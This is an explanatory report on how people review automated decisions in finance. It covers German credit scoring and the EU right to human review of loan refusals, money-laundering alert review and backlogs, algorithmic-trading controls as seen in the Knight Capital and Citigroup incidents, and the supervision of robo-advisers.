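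## How does human review work in lending and financial-crime checks?

In consumer lending, bank staff mainly review the applications that a scoring system can't settle, so an application that the system confidently but wrongly refuses may get no human review. In money-laundering checks, staff review the alerts that a system raises and close nearly all of them, so the main danger is that they close one they should have pursued.

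### From application to traffic light

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, examines who does what in German decisions on consumer loans of up to about €1 million. It draws on interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders.

A customer applies for a loan online or at a branch. The bank rates her from its own data, such as her income, spending and account history. It also gets a score from a credit bureau, usually SCHUFA, which reflects missed payments, credit cards and current loans. The bank's system combines the two and shows a traffic light. Green means staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the system can't produce a recommendation, and the front-desk employee passes the application to a risk analyst.

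Front-desk staff have practically no discretion over a clear green or red, according to the institute's longer report in German, *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025). On a yellow, they can add a recommendation, but the analyst doesn't have to follow it. The system shows the score and the data behind it only if staff look them up, which they rarely do. As a result, the person who talks to the customer often doesn't know how the system used the customer's information.

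The risk analyst works under much better conditions. He sees the automated rating and everything else the bank knows, and he may set a higher or lower rating. The interviewees said analysts usually make one or two decisions a day. The employee in the loan example has four minutes for the file, whereas an analyst with half a day could read all twelve payslips and phone the applicant's employer.

The study is evidence of good working conditions but not of good judgement, because it did not measure how often analysts were right. One adviser described how a credit department can turn down a customer because another customer in the same industry once defaulted. The department is drawing on experience, but a single memorable default is weak evidence about the next borrower.

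### Who reviews a wrong red?

Züger and colleagues report that more senior staff recheck a red result only if a front-desk employee spots an exception or the customer expressly asks for a recheck.

The parental-leave refusal would be a red light, because the woman's score is below the cut-off and the system cannot detect that the case is doubtful. If the light had been yellow, an analyst with hours to review the case would probably have found the two latest payslips.

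An attentive adviser can rescue such a case. René Stephan, an adviser at HypoVereinsbank, told the researchers about parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan. He had not expected the bank to agree, but a colleague found their situation understandable and told him to process the application manually. He also described a couple in which the man had taken severance pay ten months before his pension began. The money easily covered the gap, but the system registered only that he had no income.

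These customers needed an adviser who understood their circumstances and a colleague who was willing to bypass the system. Someone who applies online may have neither. One banker complained that online forms have no free-text field, so customers can't explain anything the form doesn't ask about. Züger and colleagues warn that further automation could leave applicants as the only humans in the loop, responsible for making their own circumstances fit the form.

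Reviewing every red application would take a lot of analyst time. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, of which 100 turn yellow and 200 turn red. At two decisions a day, one analyst would need 50 working days for the yellow cases and another 100 for the red ones.

Some staff also misunderstood how the system worked. Employees who worked closely with it called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. In the parental-leave case, an employee who believes the system has learned from thousands of borrowers may assume that its recommendation reflects how returning parents have repaid in the past. But a system of fixed rules accounts for parental leave only if someone at the bank wrote a rule for it. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), the institute's English summary, warns that this lack of knowledge can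 lead staff either to accept recommendations uncritically or to question them too much.

The institute acknowledges that it saw only a small part of the industry and that other lenders may work differently. Larger loans get more attention. BaFin, the German financial regulator, says that bank employees verify the data and the value of the collateral even when a bank decides on a building loan online within minutes. Corporate loans above a certain size require a second vote, and staff must document their risk assessment. These safeguards depend on how much the bank could lose, and refusing a £10,000 loan costs the bank very little, even though it may matter a great deal to the applicant.

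### What do overrides reveal about an underwriter?

Lenders that let underwriters, the staff who decide whether to lend, override an applicant's score usually record when they do. A low-side override approves an applicant whom the score would refuse, and a high-side override refuses one whom the score would approve. The underwriter picks a reason code for each override, such as "income since recovered" or "undisclosed debt". The lender then tracks who defaults, but it can do this only for applicants who were given loans, so it can't observe whether those refused by a high-side override would have repaid.

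| Score recommends | Underwriter decides | Type of decision | Does the lender see whether the person repays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approval | Agreement | Yes |
| Approval | Refusal | High-side override | No |
| Refusal | Approval | Low-side override | Yes |
| Refusal | Refusal | Agreement | No |

Low-side overrides, in which an underwriter approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off, are the most informative. Suppose a lender's underwriters approve 200 such applicants in a year, and the score predicts that 12% of them, or 24, will default. If only 12 default, the underwriters are probably noticing something that the score does not capture. If 24 default, their reasons for approving these applicants did not predict repayment any better than the score did.

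The comparison has two weaknesses. The 12% is uncertain because the lender has rarely lent to people below the cut-off. It also takes many loans to judge one underwriter. At that rate, an underwriter with 20 low-side overrides would expect two or three defaults. If he has one or none, he may be a good judge, but an underwriter who picked at random would do as well about 29% of the time.

High-side overrides leave no such record. In an interview with Züger and colleagues, a researcher recalled a lender's representative saying that his bank would refuse even a consumer loan that looked good on paper if the employee had a bad gut feeling. The bank can count these refusals and read the reason codes, but it will never find out whether those customers would have repaid, so an employee's poor instincts could go undetected for a whole career.

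A lender can learn something about refusals by assigning files to underwriters at random. Suppose two underwriters each receive 1,000 yellow cases. Anna approves 300, of whom 15 default. Ben approves 200, of whom 14 default. Anna has approved 285 good borrowers and Ben 186. Random assignment made the two sets of files roughly alike, so Ben must have refused about 99 more good borrowers than Anna, although nobody can tell which of his refusals they were. The comparison is less clear if Anna also has many more defaults than Ben, because the lender then has to weigh extra good loans against extra bad ones.

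Many lenders also limit the override rate. If underwriters approve a large share of applicants whose scores would mean refusal, they may be ignoring the score, or the score may no longer suit the people who apply. A limit guards against the first problem but can make the second worse, because an underwriter who has used up the month's overrides may have to refuse a parent who has returned to work, however clear her payslips are.

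Override records can also reveal discrimination. In 1999, the US Justice Department settled a case against Deposit Guaranty National Bank in Mississippi, which it accused of letting staff override credit scores in ways that disadvantaged Black applicants for home improvement loans. The bankers and recruiters in the European Commission's experiment tended to favour their own nationality, with or without an AI. A lender can check for such bias by comparing override rates between groups of applicants with similar scores, without knowing who would have repaid.

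The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, covered overrides in its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. Regulators have since withdrawn that guidance (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). Lenders still have good commercial reasons to monitor overrides, but mainly those that lead to bad loans, which show up in their accounts.

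### The new right to a human review in the EU

An applicant refused credit in the EU can now ask for a person to review the decision. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 required member states to apply their new rules from 20 November 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reports. Germany's parliament passed its version, the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), in April. The German law applies from the same day, according to Omlor's *Problemschwerpunkte des reformierten Verbraucherdarlehensrechts*.

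Article 18(8), in the text published by the Council of the EU, gives the consumer a right to human intervention, which consists of three things:

- a clear explanation of the creditworthiness assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- the chance to express her own point of view;
- a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

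The right applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on such processing. A lender therefore can't avoid a review under the directive by pointing to an employee who clicked "confirm".

The directive's rules for the original assessment indicate what the reviewer must reassess, though the directive doesn't describe how to carry out the review. The lender has to use relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and verify it appropriately, if necessary against independent documents. An employee who recalculated the twelve-month average and got £1,630 again would have checked the arithmetic, but hardly whether the woman can repay. To check that, he needs her payslips and probably her employer's letter. He also can't approve the loan out of sympathy,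 because a lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations.

Article 18 sets no deadline for the review. It also doesn't require the reviewer to know how the system fails, or to be someone other than the person who confirmed the refusal. The directive's preamble calls for staff to have adequate knowledge and competence but lets the lender prove this for the company as a whole, though member states may set requirements for individuals. The preamble also excludes IT staff in support roles from this requirement, so it might not cover the analyst who knows about the averaging.

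The directive does more for applicants who would otherwise never have complained. A lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant without delay. If the assessment relied on automated processing, a letter that cites only "affordability" would not be enough, because the lender must also mention the automated processing, the right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision.

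German data protection authorities had already fined lenders for not adequately explaining automated refusals. In 2023, Berlin's commissioner fined a bank €300,000 after it automatically refused a credit card to an applicant with a good SCHUFA score and a regular high income. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring in general terms and would not explain what had counted against him. In 2025, Hamburg's commissioner fined another financial company €492,000 after it automatically refused card applications from customers with good credit and failed to explain the decisions adequately.

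Both fines concerned explanations, and neither authority had to decide whether anyone at the company could have recognised a wrong refusal. Still, an employee who can't find out why the system refused a customer with a high income and a good score has little chance of judging whether the refusal was right.

### Challenging a model and judging an applicant

US bank regulators have a standard called effective challenge for people who question automated systems, but it applies to models rather than individual decisions. The version now in force is in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued on 17 April 2026. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes. They need expertise,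 enough independence to stay objective, and "the organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

The guidance replaced SR 11-7, a 2011 document that described effective challenge as a combination of incentives, competence and influence. SR 11-7 linked incentives to pay, corporate culture and separation from the model's developers. The new definition replaces incentives with independence, which is slightly different. An employee outside the development team is independent of it, but may still lose a bonus by delaying the launch of a profitable model. The new text mentions misaligned incentives only in a later passage on roles and responsibilities.

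Other changes make the guidance weaker or narrower. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year, while the new guidance lets the timing vary with the model and its use. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, though KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about them.

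The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it. A traffic light like the German one might therefore not count as a model in the United States, even though it determines which applicants get a human reviewer. The bureau score that feeds into it would count, since it is a statistical estimate.

Someone can be good at challenging a model and still be no help to a particular applicant. Suppose experts at the bank in the loan example compare the score's predictions with what 40,000 borrowers did, and only 200 of those borrowers were parents just back from leave. Even if the model misjudged all 200, its overall accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point, and the experts might reasonably approve it. They would also have no results for the parents whom the bank refused.

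Underwriters and model experts can help each other if the bank connects their work. The Federal Reserve notes that feedback from a model's users can improve its development. If underwriters record "back from parental leave" as the reason for 60 overrides in a year, the experts have evidence that the averaging rule is at fault and are in a position to get it changed.

### What happens to a money-laundering alert?

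Banks also use models to look for money laundering, which means disguising where criminal money came from. These models monitor customers' transactions and raise an alert when something looks unusual. The 2026 guidance replaced a separate US statement on these models.

Suppose a café normally receives about £9,000 a month. In one week, it receives £60,000 from four companies that have never paid it before, and sends £57,000 abroad. The bank's system raises an alert. A first-level reviewer looks at the customer's file, the transactions and any earlier alerts. If the file shows that the owner has just sold a second café and had borrowed from relatives overseas to buy it, the reviewer notes the explanation and closes the alert. Otherwise, the reviewer escalates it to an investigator, who finds out what the four companies do and who owns them.

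In the United Kingdom, an investigator who remains suspicious passes the alert to the bank's nominated officer, who decides whether to send a suspicious activity report to the National Crime Agency. Banks in the United States generally have 30 days to file such a report after first detecting facts that may justify it. Later, quality-control staff re-examine a sample of alerts, which should include some that the first reviewer closed.

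The reviewer can't ask the customer for help as freely as a loan officer can. She may ask what a payment was for, but it can be a crime to let a customer know about a report or an investigation. The café owner may never learn that anyone suspected him, and so never get a chance to correct a misunderstanding.

The reviewer only has to decide whether there are grounds to suspect that the café is laundering money, not whether it actually is. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the English Court of Appeal described suspicion as thinking that there is a possibility, more than fanciful, that the relevant facts exist. By that standard, her decision can be reasonable even if a customer she escalates turns out to be innocent, or one she clears turns out to be a criminal with convincing false invoices.

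For this reason, figures on "false" alerts measure only how many alerts lead to no report. In *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. If every report had come from a separate alert, 4% of alerts would have led to one. The true share may differ, because one report can combine several alerts and some reports begin with a tip from staff. The institute wanted lighter rules, so it had an interest in showing wasted effort, but even if the true share were several times higher, most alerts would have led to no report.

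The same banks employed more than 14,000 people on money-laundering and sanctions compliance, an average of over 1,100 alerts a year per person. Many of them had jobs other than reviewing alerts, so the reviewers must have handled considerably more.

The bank eventually dismisses so many alerts that a reviewer who closed every one would agree with its final conclusion about 96% of the time. A tired alert reviewer therefore rubber-stamps by rejecting the system's output, whereas a tired lending employee does so by confirming it. In lending, a high override rate suggests that the employee is at least thinking about the files, but an alert reviewer's override rate will be very high whether she reads them or not.

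A nervous reviewer can make the opposite mistake and escalate everything, since nobody will blame her for a report that leads nowhere. Among the surveyed banks that kept track, the median share of reports that prompted any follow-up from law enforcement was 4%. The police may use a report later without telling the bank, so a lack of follow-up doesn't mean the report was useless, but it leaves the reviewer without the feedback she would need to improve.

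### What happens when reviewers can't keep up?

Unreviewed alerts pile up quickly. A US Senate investigation reported in 2012 that examiners had found a backlog of more than 17,000 alerts at HSBC's American bank. At Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, customer numbers grew much faster than the compliance staff, and by late 2021 more than 100,000 alerts were waiting for review, some for months.

Coinbase hired outside contractors to clear its backlog of alerts. New York's Department of Financial Services found that the company had not supervised them properly, and that a substantial portion of the alerts they reviewed was full of errors. In January 2023, Coinbase agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance. The contractors' work would have looked like progress on a chart of outstanding alerts, and only rechecking the alerts they had closed could reveal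 the errors.

US Bank avoided a backlog by limiting how many alerts its system produced. According to the US Justice Department, the bank based the limits on how many staff it had rather than on how risky the transactions were. Employees had tested the limits by examining a sample of transactions that fell just short of triggering an alert, and found that between 30% and 80% warranted a suspicious activity report. The bank then stopped the testing. In 2018, it agreed to pay about $613 million to several authorities.

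The reviewers at US Bank may have handled every alert they received well, but they could not report transactions that the system never showed them. Quality control that sampled only finished alerts would have missed those transactions too. The transactions resemble the red applications in the German study, because in both cases a setting that the reviewer didn't choose kept the important files from her.

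At Santander UK, by contrast, the money-laundering team judged a customer correctly but lacked what the US guidance calls influence. The customer had opened an account for a small translation business and expected to receive £5,000 a month, but within six months millions of pounds were passing through the account. The team recommended closing it in March 2014, but the bank did not act until September 2015. In December 2022, the FCA fined Santander £107.8 million for failures that included this case.

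### What the Mills Review expects of underwriters

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. The FCA published his review, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), on 6 July. It makes recommendations to the regulator and does not create rules for firms.

*The Mills Review* finds that most retail firms still use AI with limited autonomy and keep people involved. It describes five levels of autonomy that firms might move through, from people using AI as a tool to people only monitoring it. At the third level, AI recommends decisions on small-business and specialist loans, while underwriters "guide edge cases". AI also sorts money-laundering alerts and proposes which to escalate, while people decide how much risk the firm should accept. At the fourth level, AI investigates suspicious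 activity and drafts the report, and an analyst approves the filing.

According to the review, it will not be enough for firms to say that a person is in the loop. They will have to specify what that person should do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, how the firm records a challenge and how escalation works. Answering these questions about the employee in the loan example would show the bank that he can't see the payslips. However, the list doesn't include checking whether the person catches errors.

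Underwriters who deal only with edge cases would never see a confident red like the parental-leave refusal. Similarly, an analyst who approves AI-drafted reports can reject a weak report that is in front of her, but she has no occasion to question an alert that the AI has already closed.

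## How are automated trading and automated advice supervised?

In fast automated trading, nobody reviews each order. People approve the algorithm before the firm uses it, set limits on the orders it can send, watch for alerts, and stop it when something goes wrong. Automated investment advice is slower, so a person can check each client's portfolio. Canada holds a registered adviser responsible for every portfolio, while Australia lets firms check a sample.

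### Why nobody reviews each order

A trading algorithm is a program that sets some or all details of an order, such as its price, size or timing. An investor who wants to buy 500,000 shares might use one to split the purchase into thousands of small orders, so that other traders don't notice the demand and raise their prices. The algorithm may cancel and replace many of those orders within a fraction of a second.

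In August 2012, a faulty trading system at Knight Capital, a US broker, sent about four million unintended orders in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. A person who spent ten seconds reviewing each order would have needed more than 11,000 hours, or over six years of full-time work.

Some firms have a trader approve orders before they go out. In a briefing for national regulators, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) says that such a firm is still engaged in algorithmic trading, because an algorithm has already set part of the order. The firm therefore can't avoid the rules on algorithms by adding a human reviewer, whereas a bank may avoid the rules on automated decisions by showing that an employee was meaningfully involved. This gives the trading firm less reason to employ a nominal reviewer.

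Most of the EU's detailed requirements for algorithmic trading are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which the UK kept after leaving the EU. The AI Act adds little for now because its list of high-risk uses does not include algorithmic trading.

### From approval to the stop button

As a first control, the EU standard requires a person chosen by senior management to authorise an algorithm's use and any substantial update. The firm must also test the algorithm away from the live market to show that it does not behave in unintended ways and that it keeps working when markets are under stress.

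The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokers in the United States, published *Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices* in 2015. It recommends that someone other than the developer test the code, that firms start with a small pilot, and that they keep a basic written summary of each algorithm so that supervisors can understand its purpose without reading code.

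The person who approves an algorithm is judging thousands of future orders at once, in markets that may not resemble past ones. If the developer presents two years of excellent test results, the approver needs to ask whether prices were calm throughout that period. The approver also has to notice when the algorithm needs a new approval. ESMA warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested.

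Next, the firm sets limits that automatically block bad orders. A price collar rejects orders too far from the current price. If a share trades at £10 and the collar is 5%, the system will not send an order to buy at £11. Other limits cap the value and volume of an order and the number of messages sent to an exchange. After a set number of repeated executions, a throttle switches the system off until a designated employee turns it back on.

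Someone has to choose these limits sensibly. Suppose a firm caps each order at £1 million. If a faulty instruction to sell £400 million of shares reaches an algorithm that splits it into 4,000 orders of £100,000, every one of those orders passes. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply the limits to the original order as well as the smaller orders, and to check the running total.

A blocked order is one of the few points where the rules require people to judge a single output. For example, a pension fund may intend to sell £60 million of one share when the limit is £50 million. The European Commission lets a firm release such an order only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management staff have verified it and a designated person has authorised it. They can settle the matter in a few minutes by phoning the client to ask whether the order is intended.

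While the algorithm runs, the trader in charge and a risk employee independent of that trader must both monitor it. The system must raise alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. At the rate Knight sent orders, more than 7,000 could go out in that time, so the alert can limit the damage but not prevent it.

A slower kind of monitoring is used to detect market manipulation, such as misleading others by placing orders with the intent to cancel them. Surveillance software generally flags suspicious orders by the next trading day, and staff investigate the alerts much as a bank investigates alerts about money laundering. If there are enough staff, they have time to compare the suspicious orders with the firm's other trades.

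Finally, the firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, an ability termed "kill functionality" in the regulation. Cancelling does not reverse completed trades, and it can be expensive. For example, a firm that has bought shares and is about to sell a matching contract to protect itself will be left with the shares and no protection. The person who decides whether to cancel therefore has minutes or less to judge whether a strange pattern is a fault or just a busy market. Someone who doesn't know the strategy may hesitate too long or stop an algorithm that was working properly.

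### Who needs a licence, and who needs to understand the system?

The US rules rely heavily on qualifications that cover a whole category of work. Under FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, a firm must assign each type of business to a registered principal, a supervisor who has normally passed a further exam. The firm must also make reasonable efforts to determine that its supervisors are qualified "by virtue of experience or training".

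The same rule calls for a registered principal to review all the firm's transactions, though presumably not one by one, and to record the review in writing. A note to the rule allows firms to concentrate on the transactions that carry the most risk. Another note, on reviewing emails and letters, states that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". This is an unusually plain rule against rubber-stamping, but it doesn't specify what the reviewer should be able to recognise in the message.

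Rule 3110 deals with pressure on the reviewer. Supervisors generally may not supervise their own work, report to the people they supervise, or have those people set their pay. Small firms can depart from this if they document why.

Since January 2017, people primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm for shares and similar securities have also had to register as securities traders and pass the Series 57 exam. The same applies to those who supervise this work day to day. FINRA's *SEC Approves Rule to Require Registration of Associated Persons* (2016) explains that each firm should have at least one person who knows both the trading strategy and its technical implementation well enough to evaluate whether the product achieves its business aims and complies with the rules.

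That is a demanding aim, and the exam does not test for it. The Series 57 has 50 multiple-choice questions on trading and record-keeping rules, and a candidate can pass without being able to read code. FINRA acknowledges in a footnote that registration equips people with "a basic level of familiarity" with the firm's regulatory obligations. A lead developer who passes has learned, for example, what counts as manipulation, but might not notice that a new algorithm manipulates prices by accident.

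The EU standard requires firms to employ enough people with the necessary skills and with technical knowledge of the algorithms, the strategies, the monitoring and the law, but it doesn't require a particular exam. The firm defines the skills, keeps them up to date through training, and evaluates them regularly. This is closer to what the work involves than the US exam is, but it lets each firm decide what its own staff must know.

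| Person | United States (FINRA) | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Lead developer of an algorithm | Series 57 exam and registration | Technical knowledge and skills that the firm defines and evaluates |
| Junior developer | Usually no registration | Skills suited to the role |
| Person monitoring an algorithm | Registration as a securities trader | Trader in charge, plus independent risk staff who can challenge the trader |
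| Compliance staff | Periodic training suggested | General understanding of the algorithms, skill in following up alerts, and authority to challenge |
| Technician who installs the code | Usually no registration | Skills suited to the role |

Neither system ties its requirements to a particular algorithm, whereas a pilot's type rating covers one family of aircraft. A securities trader who has supervised a slow algorithm for pension funds may move without another exam to one that trades thousands of times a second. The FCA found that some UK firms keep an inventory listing who may operate each algorithm, which partly substitutes for an algorithm-specific requirement.

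Under the US rule, if a broker buys an algorithm designed by an outside company and does not significantly modify it, nobody at the broker has to register as its designer. The person who monitors its performance must still be a securities trader, but that trader may know what the algorithm is supposed to do without knowing how it works.

### Can compliance staff challenge the traders?

A compliance officer who suspects that an algorithm is distorting prices has to persuade the people who built it and profit from it. The European Commission requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of their firm's algorithms and to stay in continuous contact with people who know them in detail. This resembles the "team-in-the-loop" that the Dutch data protection authority suggests for decisions that one person can't judge alone.

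The Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covers ten firms that trade with their own money. At some, compliance staff had very strong technical knowledge and questioned developers closely about how an algorithm would behave in the market. At others, staff knew less, which limited their ability to challenge trading behaviour, and some had a weak understanding of the limits that block bad orders.

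Firms that bought their algorithms did worse in some respects. They relied on the vendor to test the algorithm in simulated markets, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how the vendor had developed it. The FCA also found that some firms had a few employees investigate a large volume of alerts about possible manipulation. Other firms did better by re-examining a random sample of closed alerts.

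The review does not report how many of the ten firms had weak compliance staff. The regulator read the firms' self-assessments, requested data and held meetings, but it did not report testing whether anyone could spot a faulty algorithm. A knowledgeable officer presumably makes a better impression in a meeting, so the findings on technical knowledge are plausible, but they are weaker evidence about who would catch an error when busy. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, disclosed that the regulator had required formal attestations from two of the firms to make sure they improved.

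Under ESMA's briefing, the head of a trading desk does not count as independent of the desk's traders. An IT department cannot serve as the independent check either, because ESMA does not consider it to have the powers and procedures to challenge a trader. The engineer who best understands the code may therefore be unable to act as the check, and the risk employee who can act may need that engineer to explain what is happening.

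Because compliance staff need a general understanding of how the algorithms operate, the briefing also concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm has to be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. ESMA's guidance is not binding, and it doesn't define how good the explanation must be. A compliance officer could understand a clear explanation of a model's main inputs and still be unable to tell that it will sell heavily the next time prices fall.

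Employees' knowledge of a problem is also of little use if managers don't act on it. Two Sigma, a US investment firm that relies on computer models, agreed in January 2025 to pay $90 million in penalties to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Employees had recognised by March 2019 that too many people could alter the models' settings, but the firm did not fix this until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee changed settings on more than a dozen models without authorisation, which reduced the returns of some clients' funds. The firm repaid them $165 million. The employees who raised the problem showed good judgement, but they lacked the influence that US bank regulators consider part of "effective challenge".

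### What could people have seen at Knight Capital?

Knight Capital's order-routing system took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the market. In July 2012, the firm prepared new code for the system. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician failed to copy the code to one of the servers, and no other technician checked the work.

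That server still held an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once activated it. When the market opened on 1 August, customer orders flipped the switch and the server began running the old program. The program should have stopped sending child orders once it had filled the parent order, but Knight had moved the counting function to another part of the system years earlier and never retested the program.

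Knight Capital's server was meant to fill only 212 customer orders, according to City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). It kept buying and selling for 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy.

People had three chances to see the problem. The first was before the launch, when a second technician who compared the servers would have found that one had different code. The comparison would have required no knowledge of financial markets.

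The next chance to catch the problem came that morning, when 97 automated emails identified an error before the market opened, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The emails began at about eight o'clock, an hour and a half before trading started, which left plenty of time to switch off a server. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, so staff generally did not review them.

However, reading the emails might not have been enough, because they referred to Power Peg as "disabled". A newer employee might have found that reassuring, while one who knew that the firm had abandoned Power Peg nine years earlier would have wondered why it appeared in a server's emails at all.

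Once trading began, senior staff noticed large positions building up but didn't know the cause. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then started running Power Peg as well, and the losses grew faster. The staff had the authority to act, but they didn't understand how their system was failing well enough to repair it. Stopping all trading would have required less understanding.

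The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million for lacking adequate safeguards. It was the SEC's first case under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to an exchange.

FINRA's later registration requirement would probably not have covered the technician. The 2016 notice excludes people who integrate an algorithm into a firm's systems and test the connections, because FINRA does not consider that work design or development. The exclusion is reasonable for an exam about trading rules. Knowing the definition of market manipulation would not have helped anyone copy a file to eight servers, though having a second person check the work against a checklist would have.

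### Why did a Citigroup trader click past 711 warnings?

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The TRADE's *Trader’s error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty* reports that the trader typed this figure into the quantity field instead of the value field. Each unit was worth about $7,650, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

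A pop-up then listed 711 warning messages, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could dismiss them all without reading the rest, and did so.

Citigroup's automatic limits blocked $255 billion of the basket. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in pieces over the day (Financial Institutions News, *FCA and PRA fine £60m for failures in trading systems and controls*, 2024). The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges before the trader noticed and cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after the warnings. Share prices in the Nordic countries fell sharply, and the episode later led ESMA and national regulators to examine firms' limits across the EU.

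The trader could have caught this error without special expertise. The basket's total value was $444 billion instead of $58 million, more than 7,000 times too large, and anyone who works with baskets of the intended size would know it was wrong. But the trader had to notice one number among hundreds of messages, and traders who see long lists of harmless warnings every week learn to click through them.

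The trader was also reviewing their own work. Someone who believes they have just typed $58 million expects the warnings to be about something minor. A colleague without that belief might have looked at the total first. Citigroup had staff monitoring trades in real time, but the FCA found that internal alerts about the mistaken order took too long to reach someone who could act.

The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large UK financial firms, fined Citigroup £61.6 million. Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings (FCA, 2024). One of the FCA's main criticisms was that the firm had no limit that would have rejected the whole basket. Such a limit would not have relied on anyone's judgement on the day, because no genuine order from this desk could have been worth $444 billion.

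ESMA now distinguishes between hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold. It recommends requiring traders to take an active step to dismiss a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. Re-entry could still fail in a case like Citigroup's, because a trader who has confused two fields may type 58 million into the wrong one twice. Asking the trader to type the order's total value in dollars would work better, since 58 million would not match the order's actual value of $444 billion and the system could refuse to continue.

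Firms can't turn every warning into a hard block, because market conditions sometimes justify unusual orders. ESMA suggests counting how often each control is triggered to judge whether it works. If traders override a certain warning 500 times a month and are right every time, the firm should probably raise the threshold so that traders take the remaining warnings seriously.

### A registered adviser for each portfolio, or a sample of the advice?

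An automated investment adviser, often called a robo-adviser, asks a customer about age, income, goals and attitude to risk, then recommends a portfolio, usually of investment funds. FINRA does not treat software that only recommends investments as a trading algorithm, so its designers don't have to pass the Series 57 exam unless the software can also send orders to the market.

Suppose a 62-year-old has saved $200,000 and plans to retire in three years. She ticks "comfortable with risk" because she has never sold in a panic, and the system puts 85% of her money in shares. If shares fall by 30% just before she retires, she loses $51,000. An adviser who read her answers together might ask whether she could afford that loss, not just whether she would stay calm.

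In Australia, human advisers probably would not see automated advice before customers receive it. Because no human gives the advice, a 2016 guide from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), RG 255, divides the necessary competence among people in the business. At least one of the firm's responsible managers must meet the training and competence standards that apply to human advisers. Somebody must understand the rationale, risks and rules behind the algorithm, though not the computer code. A suitably qualified person must regularly review samples of the advice that customers have received.

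ASIC also expects firms to test their algorithms, control and record changes, and suspend the service if they find an error that could harm customers. The system should screen out people whose needs it can't meet. This screening depends largely on whoever writes the questions, because the software can only screen for circumstances the questions cover.

Sampling protects customers better against common errors than against rare ones. Suppose a firm has 20,000 customers and reviews the advice given to 200 of them. If an error affects 3% of customers, the sample will contain about six of them, and a competent reviewer will probably notice the pattern. If it affects only ten customers in total, the sample has about a 10% chance of including any of them.

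The reviewer also needs to compare the advice with the customer's circumstances, not just with the algorithm's rules. The rules may prescribe an 85% allocation to shares for someone who ticks "comfortable with risk". A reviewer who checks only for departures from the rules would approve that allocation even if it didn't suit the customer, much as participants in the FCA's credit experiment accepted refusals that correctly followed a bad rule.

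Canada's securities regulators took a different approach in their 2015 guidance, which made no exception for online advice. A registered advising representative remains responsible for deciding whether the firm knows enough about each client and whether the portfolio suits them. Software can collect clients' answers and propose investments, and the adviser need not meet or phone every client. But if a client's answers conflict or leave doubts, the adviser must contact the client before the firm invests the money.

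The Canadian adviser is well qualified for this category of work. The usual routes to registration are the Chartered Financial Analyst programme plus a year of relevant experience, or a Canadian investment management designation plus four years. Someone with that background should be able to see why a person about to retire may not want 85% of her savings in shares.

The model is affordable if the reviews are short. Reviewing 20,000 clients' portfolios at ten minutes each takes about 3,300 hours, or two people's work for a year. At thirty seconds each, it takes about 167 hours, so a firm that competes on low fees has a reason to prefer shorter reviews. The guidance makes the adviser answerable for each portfolio but sets no minimum review time and doesn't require the firm to measure how many unsuitable portfolios its advisers catch.

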